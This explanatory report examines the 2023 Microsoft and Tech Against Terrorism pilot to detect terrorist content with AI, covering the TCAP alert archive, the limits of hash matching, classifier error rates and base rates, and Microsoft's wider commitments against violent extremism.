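# Tech Against Terrorism and Microsoft: the 2023 partnership on AI detection of terrorist content

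## Terrorist content on smaller platforms and the limits of matching known files

In November 2023, Microsoft and Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that helps online services deal with terrorist material, announced a pilot project to detect such material with artificial intelligence. They planned to use the non-profit's database of verified items to improve Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's paid cloud service that scores text and images for harmful content. If the pilot worked, smaller platforms, those with few or no moderators, would get access to the tool. The material is usually called terrorist and violent extremist content (TVEC), which means anything that promotes, supports or helps terrorist or violent extremist groups or acts. Platforms could already automatically recognise files that somebody had seen before, and the case for the pilot rested largely on the material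 this method misses.

### Tech Against Terrorism

Tech Against Terrorism dates from 2016, when its founder and executive director, Adam Hadley, was a master's student at King's College London using simple language-processing software to study *Dabiq*, an Islamic State magazine. Hadley told CTC Sentinel (2025), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, that an official working at the UN Security Council noticed his dissertation. He joined a small research project funded by the Swiss government and grew it into Tech Against Terrorism, an initiative of the Security Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate. Microsoft was a founding funder. Later supporters include the governments of Switzerland, Spain, South Korea and Canada, and the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), the tech industry's counter-terrorism body.

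In 2016 Hadley also founded QuantSpark, an AI consultancy, and he still runs both it and Tech Against Terrorism. The two are separate, but QuantSpark's specialists have worked for the non-profit on what he calls almost pro bono terms, and he doubts that the non-profit would have lasted on grants and funding from technology companies alone. Their work explains how a team of five to ten people can build and maintain software. Hadley therefore talks about AI both as a counter-terrorism specialist and as someone who sells AI services.

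The main product of this arrangement is the Terrorist Content Analytics Platform (TCAP), which verifies and archives terrorist content and alerts the platforms that host it. Tech Against Terrorism launched it in November 2020 with a Canadian government grant.

### Why the material sits on small sites

Terrorist groups seldom depend on a single site. Tech Against Terrorism's *Terrorist Content Analytics Platform Transparency Report*, which covers December 2021 to November 2022, describes the usual pattern. A group posts links in its channel on a "beacon" platform, often a messaging app. The links lead to files on file-sharing services, web archives, paste sites (pages for storing plain text) and websites that the group runs. Small hosts suit the purpose because many lack the staff, technical skill or knowledge of the groups to act. A video stays in circulation as long as one host leaves it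 up.

The year's alerts fit this description. Of the 10,174 alerts the TCAP sent to 57 companies, 6,526 (64 percent) went to file-sharing services, 2,200 to archiving services and 99 to social media. File-sharing services removed 94 percent of the Islamist material identified in the alerts, while archiving services removed 48 percent.

The OECD's *Transparency reporting on terrorist and violent extremist content online* compared the 50 most popular content-sharing services with the 50 that people use most to spread terrorist and violent extremist content (TVEC), and found only ten services on both lists. In 2023, 17 of the popular services published transparency reports with information on TVEC, compared with six of the services on the other list.

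### One video's path through the TCAP

Suppose the Islamic State releases a new video and a supporter posts a link to it in a messaging channel. Tech Against Terrorism's analysts monitor such channels manually, and automated scrapers export the chats and extract the links. An analyst opens the link and checks whether the video is official output of a group on the TCAP's list. If nobody can attribute the video to a listed group, the analyst doesn't process it further. If it qualifies, the analyst records the group, host, channel, time and a short description, and notes whether the video is graphic or exposes personal data.

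Software then computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the file, and stores it in the archive with the file and notes. It emails the host a link to the video, the name of the group and any warnings. If the host has never registered with the TCAP, staff find a contact address and write to it. The alert is only advice, and the company decides what to do. The software keeps checking whether the link still works, and these checks are used to calculate the removal rates.

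Companies can dispute an alert. They did so 36 times that year, and every dispute arose from a mistake by the automatic link checker. This is only weak evidence that the verification is reliable, because a company that cannot recognise terrorist propaganda would struggle to notice a wrong label.

The TCAP's inclusion rule is deliberately narrow. It covers official material from organisations on the terrorist lists of the United Nations, the European Union and a few democracies, including the United States, Britain and Canada. (Hadley, speaking in 2025, mentioned only US designation.) It also covers manifestos and livestreams by individual attackers, such as the Christchurch gunman, if New Zealand's Classification Office has banned them. The rule gives platforms a firm legal basis, but governments have designated far fewer far-right groups than Islamist ones, and 92 percent of the year's alerts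 concerned Islamist material. The rule also excludes propaganda made by unaffiliated supporters, a gap that matters more now that supporters have image generators.

In September 2022 Canada promised a second round of funding, up to 1.9 million Canadian dollars, for more alerts and the archive. Justin Trudeau announced it at a summit of the Christchurch Call, the 2019 pledge by governments and technology companies to eliminate TVEC online. By the end of 2024 Tech Against Terrorism had identified over 55,000 web addresses, sent over 34,000 alerts and extended its list to 54 entities. An undated page from Tech Against Terrorism lists 53,990 files in the archive and 213,512 hashed items. In July 2025 Hadley said his team had reported "hundreds of thousands" of pieces of content, which is closer to the number of hashed items than to the number of alerts.

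The latest figure comes from an experiment between 15 October and 15 November 2025, in which Tech Against Terrorism's analysts tested how many addresses they could report in a month. They reported 10,000 in 30 days, more than half their total for the 2021–22 reporting year, and did not reach a limit. According to the organisation's *Beyond 10,000 URLs*, 26.3 percent of the addresses still worked at the time of publication.

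In 2025 most of the material was on social media and archiving services, but the analysts had also changed how they searched. In 2021–22 they followed links out of terrorist channels, a method that leads to file hosts. In 2025 they typed keywords into the search boxes of major platforms. Neither method yields a random sample, so the two sets of figures cannot show whether the material moved from small platforms to large ones. They still cast doubt on the view that terrorist content persists mainly because small companies lack tools, since large companies have the tools and a handful of people found thousands of items on their services with elementary searches.

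### How hash matching works

Someone finds a file and confirms that it is terrorist content. A program then reduces the file to a hash, which is added to a list that platforms share. When a user uploads something, the platform computes its hash and checks it against the list. If it finds a match, it blocks the upload or passes it to a moderator. The platform needs no expert in jihadist media, and nobody has to circulate the file itself. GIFCT runs a shared database of this kind for its members, and its *Annual and Transparency Report 2025* (2026) lists hash sharing among the forum's four key tools.

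The type of hash determines how much a file can change before matching fails. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash records coarse features, such as which parts of a picture are lighter than their neighbours. Shrinking or resaving the picture flips only a few bits of the hash, and the software treats two files as the same if their hashes differ by no more than a set number of bits.

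Raising the number of bits by which two hashes may differ and still match catches more altered copies, but it also produces more false positives (harmless items that the system flags), which somebody at a small company has to review. If hashes are 64 bits long, and those of unrelated pictures resemble each other no more than two series of coin tosses would, two such hashes will differ by ten bits or fewer about once in 100 million comparisons. But the system compares every upload with the entire list, so with 213,512 entries, about one harmless upload in 470 would match something. With a limit of twelve bits, about one in twenty would. Longer hashes greatly reduce these rates, but raising the limit still increases them.

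Hash matching finds copies and near-copies of known files. A heavy crop, a new border or a fresh edit of old scenes can change a file too much for it to fall within the match threshold. Hash matching can't detect a new video at any threshold until somebody has found it, verified it and added it to a list.

The lists for terrorist material are also short compared with databases for child sexual abuse material, which often hold millions of hashes. Tech Against Terrorism gives two reasons: verification is slow because whether terrorist content breaks a rule often depends on context, and work on terrorist content lacks the decades of law and investment behind child protection.

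Supporters of terrorist groups can evade matching without advanced technology. *Coordinating Through Chaos* (Ayad, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, examined 500 accounts, channels and websites that supported the Islamic State in December 2025 and January 2026. Supporters blurred the group's logo, opened a video with three seconds of a harmless still, or edited several official videos into one. A TikTok account that posted snippets of official videos from the group's founding years drew more than 283,000 views. Hash lists ought to contain old official videos, so either the edits defeated the matching or the platforms were not matching thoroughly. Ayad could not establish why such accounts were doing better than before.

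### What generative AI changes

In November 2023 Tech Against Terrorism published *Early Terrorist Adoption of Generative AI*, a briefing on terrorists' use of the technology. The organisation had archived over 5,000 AI-made items from terrorist and violent extremist spaces. Its analysts had seen a pro-Islamic State group's guide to using ChatGPT safely, a channel of pro-Nazi images, a supporter who claimed to have transcribed and translated a leader's message with an AI tool, and al-Qaeda-aligned posters that were very probably based on AI images. The analysts called this "tentative experimentation", and these examples gave little evidence of systematic use.

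The organisation's own text gives 5,000 items as a total, although some press reports gave it as a weekly figure. Tech Against Terrorism's *Terrorist Use of Generative AI* likewise describes a first analysis of 5,000 pieces. The archive's later growth also fits this reading. Tech Against Terrorism's *OpenAI Report Highlights Need to Tackle Disinformation Actors* records that the archive held over 20,000 AI-made items in mid-2024. At 5,000 a week it would have held about 150,000, but it grew by closer to 500 a week. Analysts may well have seen more than they archived, and the organisation thought that messaging apps held far more, but it published no weekly rate.

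Hadley told WIRED, in remarks that The Jerusalem Post repeated, that terrorists who altered pictures in bulk with AI tools "could well destroy hash-sharing as a solution". An image generator can turn one picture into thousands of variants, each different enough from the original to escape a match. Propagandists could always make variants by hand, but AI tools let them make one in seconds, while defenders must still find, verify and hash each one.

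By July 2025, Hadley did not think the condition in his warning had been met. "We haven't seen a big shift with AI," he told CTC Sentinel. He complained that the debate about AI was distracting people from some 400 websites that, in his team's assessment, designated groups almost certainly owned or ran. Wells (2025), in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use*, reached a similar view two months later. Islamic State supporters' use of AI newsreaders in 2024 had attracted much attention but had not become regular practice. Wells also cites one of the few percentages available, which is that AI-made content appeared in about 2 percent of posts on X by a range of UK far-right groups and personalities between January and May 2025. Most of that content would fall outside the TCAP's rule, so the figure is a poor guide to the output of designated groups.

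The research from 2026 gives no overall share either, and its findings are mixed. An analysis published in CTC Sentinel in May 2026 found limited evidence that generative AI fundamentally alters terrorism. Ayad saw supporters experimenting with AI audio and newscasts, but found their methods of evading moderators unchanged. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke trace the Islamic State's AI propaganda mainly to supporters and see little evidence that it has enlarged the audience or brought in recruits.

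By autumn 2026, researchers had more AI-generated material to study. ISD's *Generation ‘Slop Jihad’* (2026), published in September, describes crude comic clips, including one of Osama bin Laden as a DJ. ISD found that supporters use some of the clips to taunt Shias, Yazidis and Christians. In October, Stuart Macdonald and Allysa Czerwinsky reported in VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) that jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists and nihilistic networks all used AI to make or edit images and video. Much of the jihadist material avoided gore, which can trigger moderation systems, and showed lions, horsemen and scenes of prayer instead. On 2 December, Juelich wrote in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) that Boko Haram had built AI into its combat and daily operations. This concerns fighting more than propaganda,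 but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that terrorists are only experimenting with AI. Hadley's 2025 judgement may be out of date for supporters' short videos, but nothing published in 2026 clearly overturns it for the official output of designated groups.

A newly generated image of a lion or horseman does not match any earlier file. To catch it, a platform needs a classifier, a model that estimates whether an item belongs to a category even if nobody has seen that item before. Hadley had this in mind in November 2023, when he proposed working with Microsoft to find out whether the archive could help build a system to detect AI-made material. Tech Against Terrorism's *Here's How Violent Extremists Are Exploiting Generative AI tools* (2023) reproduces the WIRED passage containing his proposal.

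## What the November 2023 pilot set out to build and test

Microsoft and Tech Against Terrorism announced their partnership on 9 November 2023, the day before a Christchurch Call summit in Paris. The tool they described would flag terrorist and violent extremist content (TVEC) in text, images and video, whether or not it was made with AI.

### The terms

Under the terms Tech Against Terrorism published, it would give Microsoft secure access to the TCAP, its archive of verified terrorist material, and Microsoft would contribute its AI technology. They would use the archive and "the latest generative AI models" to assess Azure AI Content Safety and make it better at flagging terrorist and violent extremist content.

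The partners planned to use the tool first in the TCAP, where it would flag possible TVEC for people to review. They didn't name the reviewers, but the TCAP's analysts were the obvious candidates because they already verify what enters the archive.

"If successful", the pilot could let the partners later offer the tool to smaller platforms and non-profits through the TCAP. Another passage in the same document has firmer wording: Microsoft "will enable" Tech Against Terrorism to give its network of smaller platforms access if the tool proves effective across several types of content. Neither passage includes a threshold for success, a date or a price.

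The partners also aimed to give a briefing on their initial findings after six months, around May 2024. They did not name an outside evaluator or promise to publish the test data.

### How a classifier works

To build a classifier, people label many items, for instance as terrorist or not. Software then adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs mostly agree with the labels. The model gives each new item a score, and the platform flags items that score above a threshold. If a group's posters tend to share a flag, a typeface and certain phrases, a new poster can score highly even though its hash matches nothing.

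Developers keep some of the labelled items out of training and use them to test the model. Macdonald, Mattheis and Wells explain the trade-off in *Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Identify Terrorist Content Online*, a report for a European project to which Tech Against Terrorism belonged. Training on more items makes the model more likely to learn useful patterns, but it leaves fewer items for testing, so developers can be less sure how the model will perform on other content.

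Hash matching finds files that closely resemble ones somebody has already judged, whereas a classifier makes a statistical guess about a file that perhaps nobody has judged. With either method, a stricter threshold reduces false positives but misses more items.

### Azure AI Content Safety in late 2023

Microsoft had made Azure AI Content Safety generally available on 17 October 2023, three weeks before it announced the pilot. According to Louise Han's *Announcing General Availability of Azure AI Content Safety* (2023), the service checked text and images for hate, violence, self-harm and sexual content, and returned a severity score for each category. The full scale ran from 0 to 7, and a shorter version used only 0, 2, 4 and 6.

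The customer then decided what to do with the scores. Microsoft's 2023 brochure *AI-powered content safety* suggested automatically blocking high-risk items, sending medium-risk items to a moderator and automatically approving low-risk items. The pilot's rule was more cautious, requiring a person to review whatever the tool flags.

Terrorism was not one of the four categories. The September 2024 version of Microsoft's *Harm categories in Azure AI Content Safety* places terrorist material in the violence category. For text, it puts promotion of terrorism and its propaganda at level 6, and content that supports terrorist organisations and radicalises or trains people at level 7. Image ratings depend mostly on the amount of gore. A killing by a group with visible Islamic State flags is rated "High", but the flag of the Islamic State or al-Qaeda is an example of "Low". A platform that followed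 the brochure's advice might therefore approve a picture of the flag without human review. The jihadist images of horsemen and prayer that researchers described in 2026 might not be classed as violence at all.

Language coverage was another gap. The November 2024 version of Microsoft's *Transparency Note* on the service lists eight supported languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. Arabic is not among them, although most of the TCAP's alerts concerned Islamist material. The partners may have used other models for Arabic, but they did not say so.

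The announced scope also went beyond the public product. According to the announcement, Azure AI Content Safety "utilizes next-generation multimodal models to track TVEC" in text, images and video. The law firm Wiggin, in *Terrorist content*, took this to mean that the service could already track all three. But Han's post mentioned only text and images, and the features that Microsoft added in November 2023 dealt with attempts to trick language models and with copyrighted text. A year later, the *Transparency Note* still listed text and images as the only inputs. A developer could cut a video into still frames and submit each one as an image, but would lose the soundtrack and the order of events. Microsoft may also have had video models that it did not sell. On the public evidence, though, the pilot still had to build video detection.

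### How TCAP material could help

The partners published no method, so what follows is a description of what such an archive makes possible.

The simplest use of verified TCAP items is to test the existing service. Engineers could run the items through it and count how many received, say, a violence score of 4 or more. The rest would be false negatives (harmful items the system misses), and sorting them by group, language and format would show where the service was weak.

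To improve the service, engineers could train its models further on TCAP examples. The brochure describes the image model, Florence, as easy to adapt to new tasks. Engineers could also give a generative model a written definition of TVEC and a few labelled examples, then use it to classify each new item. Microsoft later sold a "custom categories" feature for which the customer supplies a definition and samples of what does and doesn't belong.

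Harmless samples would have been harder to gather than terrorist ones, because the TCAP archives only terrorist content. To measure false positives, the partners would have needed a large collection of harmless material from elsewhere, including news reports about terrorism, ordinary Arabic religious videos and footage from the Syrian war. They would also have had to make sure that copies of the same video didn't end up in both the training set and the test set, since a model can score well on a near-copy of something it was trained on even if it performs poorly on new material.

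Some published research supports tuning on specialist data. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of the coded language of two extremist communities, found that further training on data from extremist platforms improved the detection of radical and toxic text. The models were encoders, which label text and do not write it. The result concerns what members of these communities write, whereas the TCAP mainly holds organisations' official releases.

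### The promised evaluation and the base-rate problem

The partners promised a "rigorous evaluation" that would measure the accuracy of the flags statistically, examine "risks to and from the technology" and assess the possible effects on human rights. They would build a framework for checking whether the tool flagged content correctly "without perpetuating bias", whether it missed terrorist content and whether it produced false positives.

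These are sensible things to measure, and a single accuracy figure could not replace them. On a hypothetical platform where 100 of 1,000,000 uploads are terrorist content, a system that never flagged anything would classify 99.99 percent of uploads correctly.

A classifier that detects 95 percent of terrorist items and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones would flag 95 of the platform's 100 terrorist items and 9,999 of its 999,900 harmless uploads. Fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. A reviewer who spent a minute on each flag would need 168 hours, more than four working weeks, to check them all. If the false positive rate fell to 0.01 percent, the classifier would wrongly flag about 100 items, roughly half of all flags would be correct, and the review would take just over three hours.

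The outcome depends as much on how rare terrorist content is as on the classifier. Suppose the TCAP's analysts run the first, cruder classifier on 1,000 links from terrorist channels, and 500 of those links lead to terrorist content.

| Hypothetical setting | Items | Terrorist items | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
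| Small platform | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Small platform | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| Links from terrorist channels | 1,000 | 500 | 1% | 475 | 5 | 99% |

A classifier can do very well in the TCAP, where the partners planned to use the tool first, and still be almost useless on an open platform. A good result in the TCAP would therefore be weak evidence that the tool was fit for the smaller platforms they hoped to help.

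The British government ran into this problem in 2018. The Home Office's *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online* announced a classifier that detected 94 percent of Islamic State propaganda "with 99.995% accuracy", and promised to share the method with smaller companies. It stated that only 50 of a million random videos would need human review. Channel 4 FactCheck's *The government is fighting ISIS online but could it censor journalists* reported that the Home Office and the developer, ASI Data Science, then admitted this was wrong. The 50 were only the false positives, and reviewers would have to check the correct flags too to find them. If the million included 100 propaganda videos, reviewers would see about 150 flags, two thirds of them correct. If it included ten, about five in six flags would be wrong despite the low error rate.

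Some commercial products do have error rates of around 1 percent. In a study commissioned by a software company, Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested the text-safety service Tuteliq Detect on fraud, bullying and four other harms. The service wrongly flagged 1.3 percent of the harmless English messages. Most of those messages were deliberately difficult, so the rate on ordinary traffic would probably be lower. Tuzhykov cautiously estimated that if 1 percent of messages were harmful, 8 to 20 percent of flags would be right, depending on the type of harm. Terrorist items on the hypothetical platform are a hundred times rarer than the harmful messages in that estimate.

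Very low error rates are also hard to prove. For some harms, Tuteliq flagged none of the roughly 115 harmless English messages in the test, but with so few messages the true rate could be as high as 3.2 percent. By the same formula, the partners would need to test about 38,000 harmless items with no wrong flags to show that the rate was below 0.01 percent. Microsoft's *Transparency Note* suggests that customers might start an evaluation with 50 items per category, which is reasonable for a first look but far too few to demonstrate a rate that low.

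### Telling promotion from opposition

The partners wrote that AI "may excel" where rules-based systems struggle, such as in distinguishing content that promotes violent extremism from content that opposes it. This is plausible because a keyword filter treats a recruiter's slogan and a newspaper's quotation of it alike, while a model that processes the whole article at least has the information it needs to tell them apart.

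Tests of commercial moderation services in 2024 were discouraging. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent over five million queries to five services, including Azure Content Moderator, an older Microsoft product than the one in the pilot. All five missed hate speech that avoided slurs, and they tended to flag counter-speech, which often repeats hateful views in order to attack them. Depending on the dataset, Microsoft's service wrongly flagged between 16 and 61 percent of harmless texts and missed between 10 and 64 percent of hateful ones. Its results were especially weak for texts about Black people and Muslims. The study covered hate speech rather than terrorist content, and a newer service might do better. But a tool tuned mostly on Islamist propaganda could easily misjudge content about Muslims too, by treating Arabic script or religious imagery as a sign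 of terrorism, so the promised check for bias was important.

Tuzhykov's results from October 2026 are more encouraging. Tuteliq flagged none of 133 warnings and educational texts and none of 126 accounts by victims of past incidents. It flagged 5.8 percent of harmless messages that differed from harmful ones by only a few words. However, language models wrote all the test messages, and real people's messages are less tidy. General-purpose models can also miss harmful content. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since superseded, detected only 35 percent of the graphic violence in one set of texts.

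Images and videos are harder to classify because the difference between promotion and opposition often depends on context outside the file. European Union law exempts material published for education, journalism, art, research or countering terrorism. The same execution video can therefore be terrorist content in a supporter's channel and lawful evidence in a researcher's archive, and a classifier that receives only the video cannot distinguish the two. In 2017 YouTube's software removed videos by Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative website Bellingcat, after misclassifying his research as extremist material. Higgins suspected that the soundtrack and black flags had triggered the removals.

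Microsoft's own documents conflict on whether Azure AI Content Safety can take context into account. The 2023 brochure promised that it "can handle nuance and context", but the *Transparency Note* warns that it "might be unable to analyze content in context". The tool's combined analysis of text and images, which could in principle compare a picture with its caption, covers only hate. The partners' claim has gained support since 2023 for written material, but there is little reason to believe it for a picture or video without its surroundings.

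### Learning from designated organisations

Hadley hoped that AI could power "a leap forward" in detecting harmful content, including terrorist content made with generative AI. However, the TCAP mostly covers official material from designated organisations. Whether a model can generalise from this material to other content depends on how similar the two are.

New official releases are the easiest to detect, since they resemble old ones. A model may also detect a supporter's AI-generated poster if it borrows the group's flag, slogans or style. A far-right meme from someone with no group is much harder to detect, and the TCAP has few far-right examples to train a model on. Another risk is that a model will rely on logos because they are the easiest feature to learn, when Islamic State supporters already blur them.

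The Home Office's classifier had the same limitation. ASI Data Science trained it on over 1,000 Islamic State videos. The company's John Gibson told Channel 4 FactCheck that it had concentrated on official and quasi-official releases, and suggested that supporters' homemade videos might not be included. ASI focused on those releases because the Home Office cared about them most.

Research on other harms suggests the same. Tuteliq detected 94 percent of harmful messages written by Anthropic's Claude and 90 percent of those written by Google's Gemini, the two model families that generated nearly all of the test data. In a small set from a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, it detected 19 of 28, or 68 percent. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for AI moderators, found that dedicated safety classifiers raised fewer false alarms than general-purpose models but could miss more harmful content outside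 their documented coverage. Saltman and Gilmour (2025) noted in *Artificial Intelligence*, a GIFCT policy brief, that proactive detection is harder when some violent extremist groups are not on any government's list.

None of these studies tested a model trained on the TCAP, but they make it likely that such a model would detect new official propaganda much better than the work of unaffiliated extremists. Tech Against Terrorism's separate collection of AI-made items might have narrowed this gap, but the published terms mention only the TCAP.

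### Human review and its limits

The partners answered most of these objections by saying that people would review the tool's flags and make the final decisions, that specialists would use it first, and that smaller platforms would get it only if it worked. Macdonald and Staniforth, in *Tackling terrorist content online*, support human review, arguing that people are better than automated tools at judging irony and coded language, and at noticing when terrorists change tactics to avoid detection.

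Review by trained analysts is a strong safeguard inside the TCAP, because they would see a manageable number of flags, most of them probably correct. Smaller platforms have few or no moderators, and terrorist content makes up such a tiny share of their uploads that most flags would probably be wrong. The partners did not say who would review the flags on these platforms. With nobody to review them, a small company that received 10,000 flags would be tempted to delete all the flagged content or ignore all the flags.

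Reviewers also can't correct what they never see. Annotators for *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) read 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and judged 27 of them unsafe in some way. Bluesky had labelled only six of these, although every label it had applied in the sample was correct. Terrorist content is too rare for this kind of check. On the hypothetical platform, where the classifier misses five terrorist items in a million uploads, somebody would have to look through about 200,000 unflagged uploads to find one. The partners could instead submit items from the TCAP that they already knew to be terrorist and count the misses, though only for the kinds of material the archive contains.

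## The partnership among Microsoft's commitments against violent extremism

Microsoft had been making public commitments against terrorist content for seven years before the pilot. The early ones concerned its own services. From 2019 it also promised to help other companies. The pilot falls under these later promises, which are harder for outsiders to check.

### The 2016 ban and the founding of GIFCT

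On 20 May 2016 Microsoft changed its terms of use to ban terrorist content on its hosted consumer services. CNN (2016) gave the note-taking program OneNote as an example of these services. Because there is no universally accepted definition of terrorist content, Microsoft tied its own to the UN Security Council's consolidated sanctions list. The policy text, reproduced by Techaeris (2016), bans content posted by or in support of a listed organisation if the material shows graphic violence, encourages violence, endorses the organisation or its acts, or urges people to join.

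By using the UN list, Microsoft avoided having to decide for itself who was a terrorist. The list left out attackers who belonged to no listed group, although Microsoft's terms already prohibited hate speech and advocacy of violence. By the end of 2023, Microsoft had widened the rule to cover violent extremists, including people who embrace "an ideology of violence or violent hatred towards another group", according to a report required by EU law (Microsoft, 2024).

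Under its 2016 policy, Microsoft undertook to remove terrorist content when somebody reported it (notice-and-takedown), but not to look for it. That changed within about a year. In December 2016 Microsoft joined Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in creating a shared database of hashes of the most violent terrorist imagery. On 26 June 2017 the four companies announced GIFCT, which they hoped would make their services "hostile to terrorists and violent extremists" (Huddleston, 2017). The same month, Microsoft decided to use the other companies' video hashes to search for copies on its own services. Microsoft (2017) attributed the decision to its commitment to these joint efforts, so in this case voluntary cooperation did change a company's practice.

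At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes, representing only about 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts, according to GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026). A match does not trigger automatic removal, and each member decides what to do under its own rules. Members can record whether they agree that a hash belongs in the database, but only about 2 percent of hashes have this feedback, so companies rely heavily on the judgement of the member that added the hash.

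### The Christchurch Call and the nine steps

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed the attack on Facebook. Two months later New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call. Eight companies, 17 governments and the European Commission adopted it, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Eight companies & 17 govts. support Christchurch Call*.

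Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter also agreed on nine steps, which appear in full in Microsoft's *The Christchurch Call and steps to tackle terrorist and violent extremist content* (2019). Five concerned each company's own services:

- ban TVEC in the terms of use;
- give users a way to report it;
- keep investing in technology to detect and remove it;
- find suitable checks on livestreaming;
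- publish regular transparency reports.

The companies would take the other four together:

- develop shared technology;
- write a protocol for responding to attacks;
- educate the public;
- work against the hatred and bigotry behind extremism.

None of the steps had a deadline or a numerical target. Wright (2019) pointed out that they were non-binding, like the Call itself, and that Microsoft seemed to be the only one of the five to have published the full text.

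In September 2019, Microsoft (2019) reported that GIFCT had introduced the protocol. When an attacker films or livestreams a killing, GIFCT's board decides whether to activate it. If it does, members add hashes of the footage to the database and other members search for copies. The database now holds 46,280 hashes labelled with the 2022 supermarket shooting in Buffalo, New York. The founding companies also announced in September 2019 that GIFCT would become an independent non-profit with its own staff.

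In September 2022, at the Call's summit in New York, Microsoft pledged $500,000 for research on recommendation algorithms, the systems that choose what users see next. Microsoft's *Expanding our commitments to countering violent extremism online* (2022) lists Twitter, OpenMined and the governments of New Zealand and the United States as partners. They would test privacy-enhancing technologies, which can let researchers study a company's data without seeing individual users' records. Microsoft also promised to tell customers of Azure Personalizer, its recommendation service, which attributes had most influenced each recommendation. Neither commitment would detect terrorist content, though both are easier to check than a promise to improve detection.

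### The Paris summit

The Call's leaders met again at the Élysée Palace on 10 November 2023, five weeks after Hamas attacked Israel. According to ISD, whose chief executive spoke there, the agenda included AI, algorithms and the conflict in Gaza. OpenAI, Anthropic, Discord and Vimeo joined the Call. Witton (2023) reported in *Dame Jacinda Ardern's Christchurch Call grows* that Meta and Google sent no representatives. Macron told the BBC that "they don't want to play anymore".

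Ardern had stepped down as prime minister in January but still worked on the Call. In Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content*, she cited the pilot as one way AI could help reduce terrorist activity, along with cheap open-source tools and a growing safety-technology industry. She thought AI would often be faster and more reliable than human moderators and would spare them some traumatic material. She endorsed the pilot when it was a day old and had no results yet.

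She was less happy with the companies' recent conduct. She said that some were moderating less after cutting budgets and jobs, and that since the Hamas attack they had often not deployed the crisis protocols "appropriately".

Axios also reported that users of the message board 4chan had made Nazi images with Bing's AI image generator. Microsoft was therefore offering AI to detect extremist images while extremists were making them with another of its products. The nine steps, which the companies wrote in 2019 as "online content sharing service providers", deal with how content spreads and don't cover tools that create it.

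### Helping platforms that Microsoft does not run

The pilot closely fits one of the nine steps, "Shared Technology Development". Under that step, the companies promised to create shared data sets for machine learning, develop open-source or other shared tools, and enable "all companies, large and small" to deal better with TVEC on their services. Tech Against Terrorism also linked the pilot to Microsoft's commitments when it announced the project, noting that they included helping smaller platforms.

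The partnership does not fully match Microsoft's commitments. Microsoft would get access to the TCAP's data, while the published terms offered other companies only the finished tool. Azure AI Content Safety is also a commercial product, so Microsoft stood to gain from any improvement even if smaller platforms never got access.

GIFCT had not solved the small-platform problem. *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate* (Stabile, 2025) notes that GIFCT, on its first anniversary, promoted its ability to help "smaller companies who may have fewer resources". Yet only members can use its hash database. To join, a company must, among other things, ban terrorist activity in a public policy, handle reports and appeals, publish regular transparency reports and commit to the UN's human rights principles for business. Some small services meet these requirements,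 and the text-sharing site JustPaste.it is among the database's listed users, but a host without staff to answer its email probably can't. The pilot proposed working through the TCAP, which might have reached such companies without requiring them to join GIFCT.

Other organisations were trying to fill the same gap. In June 2023 GIFCT (2023) described three trials. It was working with Faculty to give small platforms free access to models that classify terrorist content. Faculty had built the Home Office's 2018 classifier under its earlier name, ASI Data Science. Tech Against Terrorism and Google's Jigsaw unit were building a tool that used web addresses from the TCAP to help small sites prioritise the reports they receive. Meta had released free software for hashing and matching files. In 2025 the Christchurch Call announced a partnership to provide smaller services with AI tools through ROOST,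 a non-profit formed by Google, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord. ROOST's tools are free and open-source, so they fit the wording of the 2019 step better than a paid Azure service does.

Helping another company is a different kind of commitment from policing OneDrive. Microsoft writes OneDrive's rules, scans the files, removes violations, hears appeals and counts the results, but on another company's site it can only supply a tool. The site's owner decides what to ban and whether anyone reviews flagged content, and the removals don't appear in Microsoft's statistics. The announcement also did not commit Microsoft to using the tool on its own services.

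### Chairing GIFCT in 2024

Courtney Gregoire, Microsoft's chief digital safety officer, chaired GIFCT's board for the company in 2024. As chair, Microsoft helped steer the organization but had no authority over what other members removed. In GIFCT's report for that year, Gregoire listed a forum in Singapore, the first of its kind outside North America, and six new members, bringing the total to 33. The board also changed its rules to make room for members outside the founding companies. Discord and Twitch hold the elected seats for 2026, according to GIFCT's *Governance*.

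Tech Against Terrorism had been mentoring companies that wanted to join GIFCT, but GIFCT redesigned the programme in the third quarter of 2024 and took the work in-house from 2025. Tech Against Terrorism therefore lost one of its ways of working with companies that needed help. Nothing suggests that the change was connected with the pilot.

### What Microsoft does on its own services

In 2025 Microsoft acted on 9,345 pieces of violent extremist and terrorist content on services such as OneDrive, Outlook, Skype and Xbox. According to Microsoft's *Digital Safety Content Report*, automated technology found 99.76 percent of them, and users or other outsiders reported the remaining 22 or so. The total excludes LinkedIn and GitHub, which publish their own reports. Microsoft acted on about 25 times as many pieces of child sexual exploitation material (237,391) on the same kinds of services.

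The 99.76 percent figure is the share of the content Microsoft acted on that was found automatically. It does not measure how much terrorist content Microsoft missed, so a service that automatically found ten known videos and overlooked a thousand new ones would score 100 percent.

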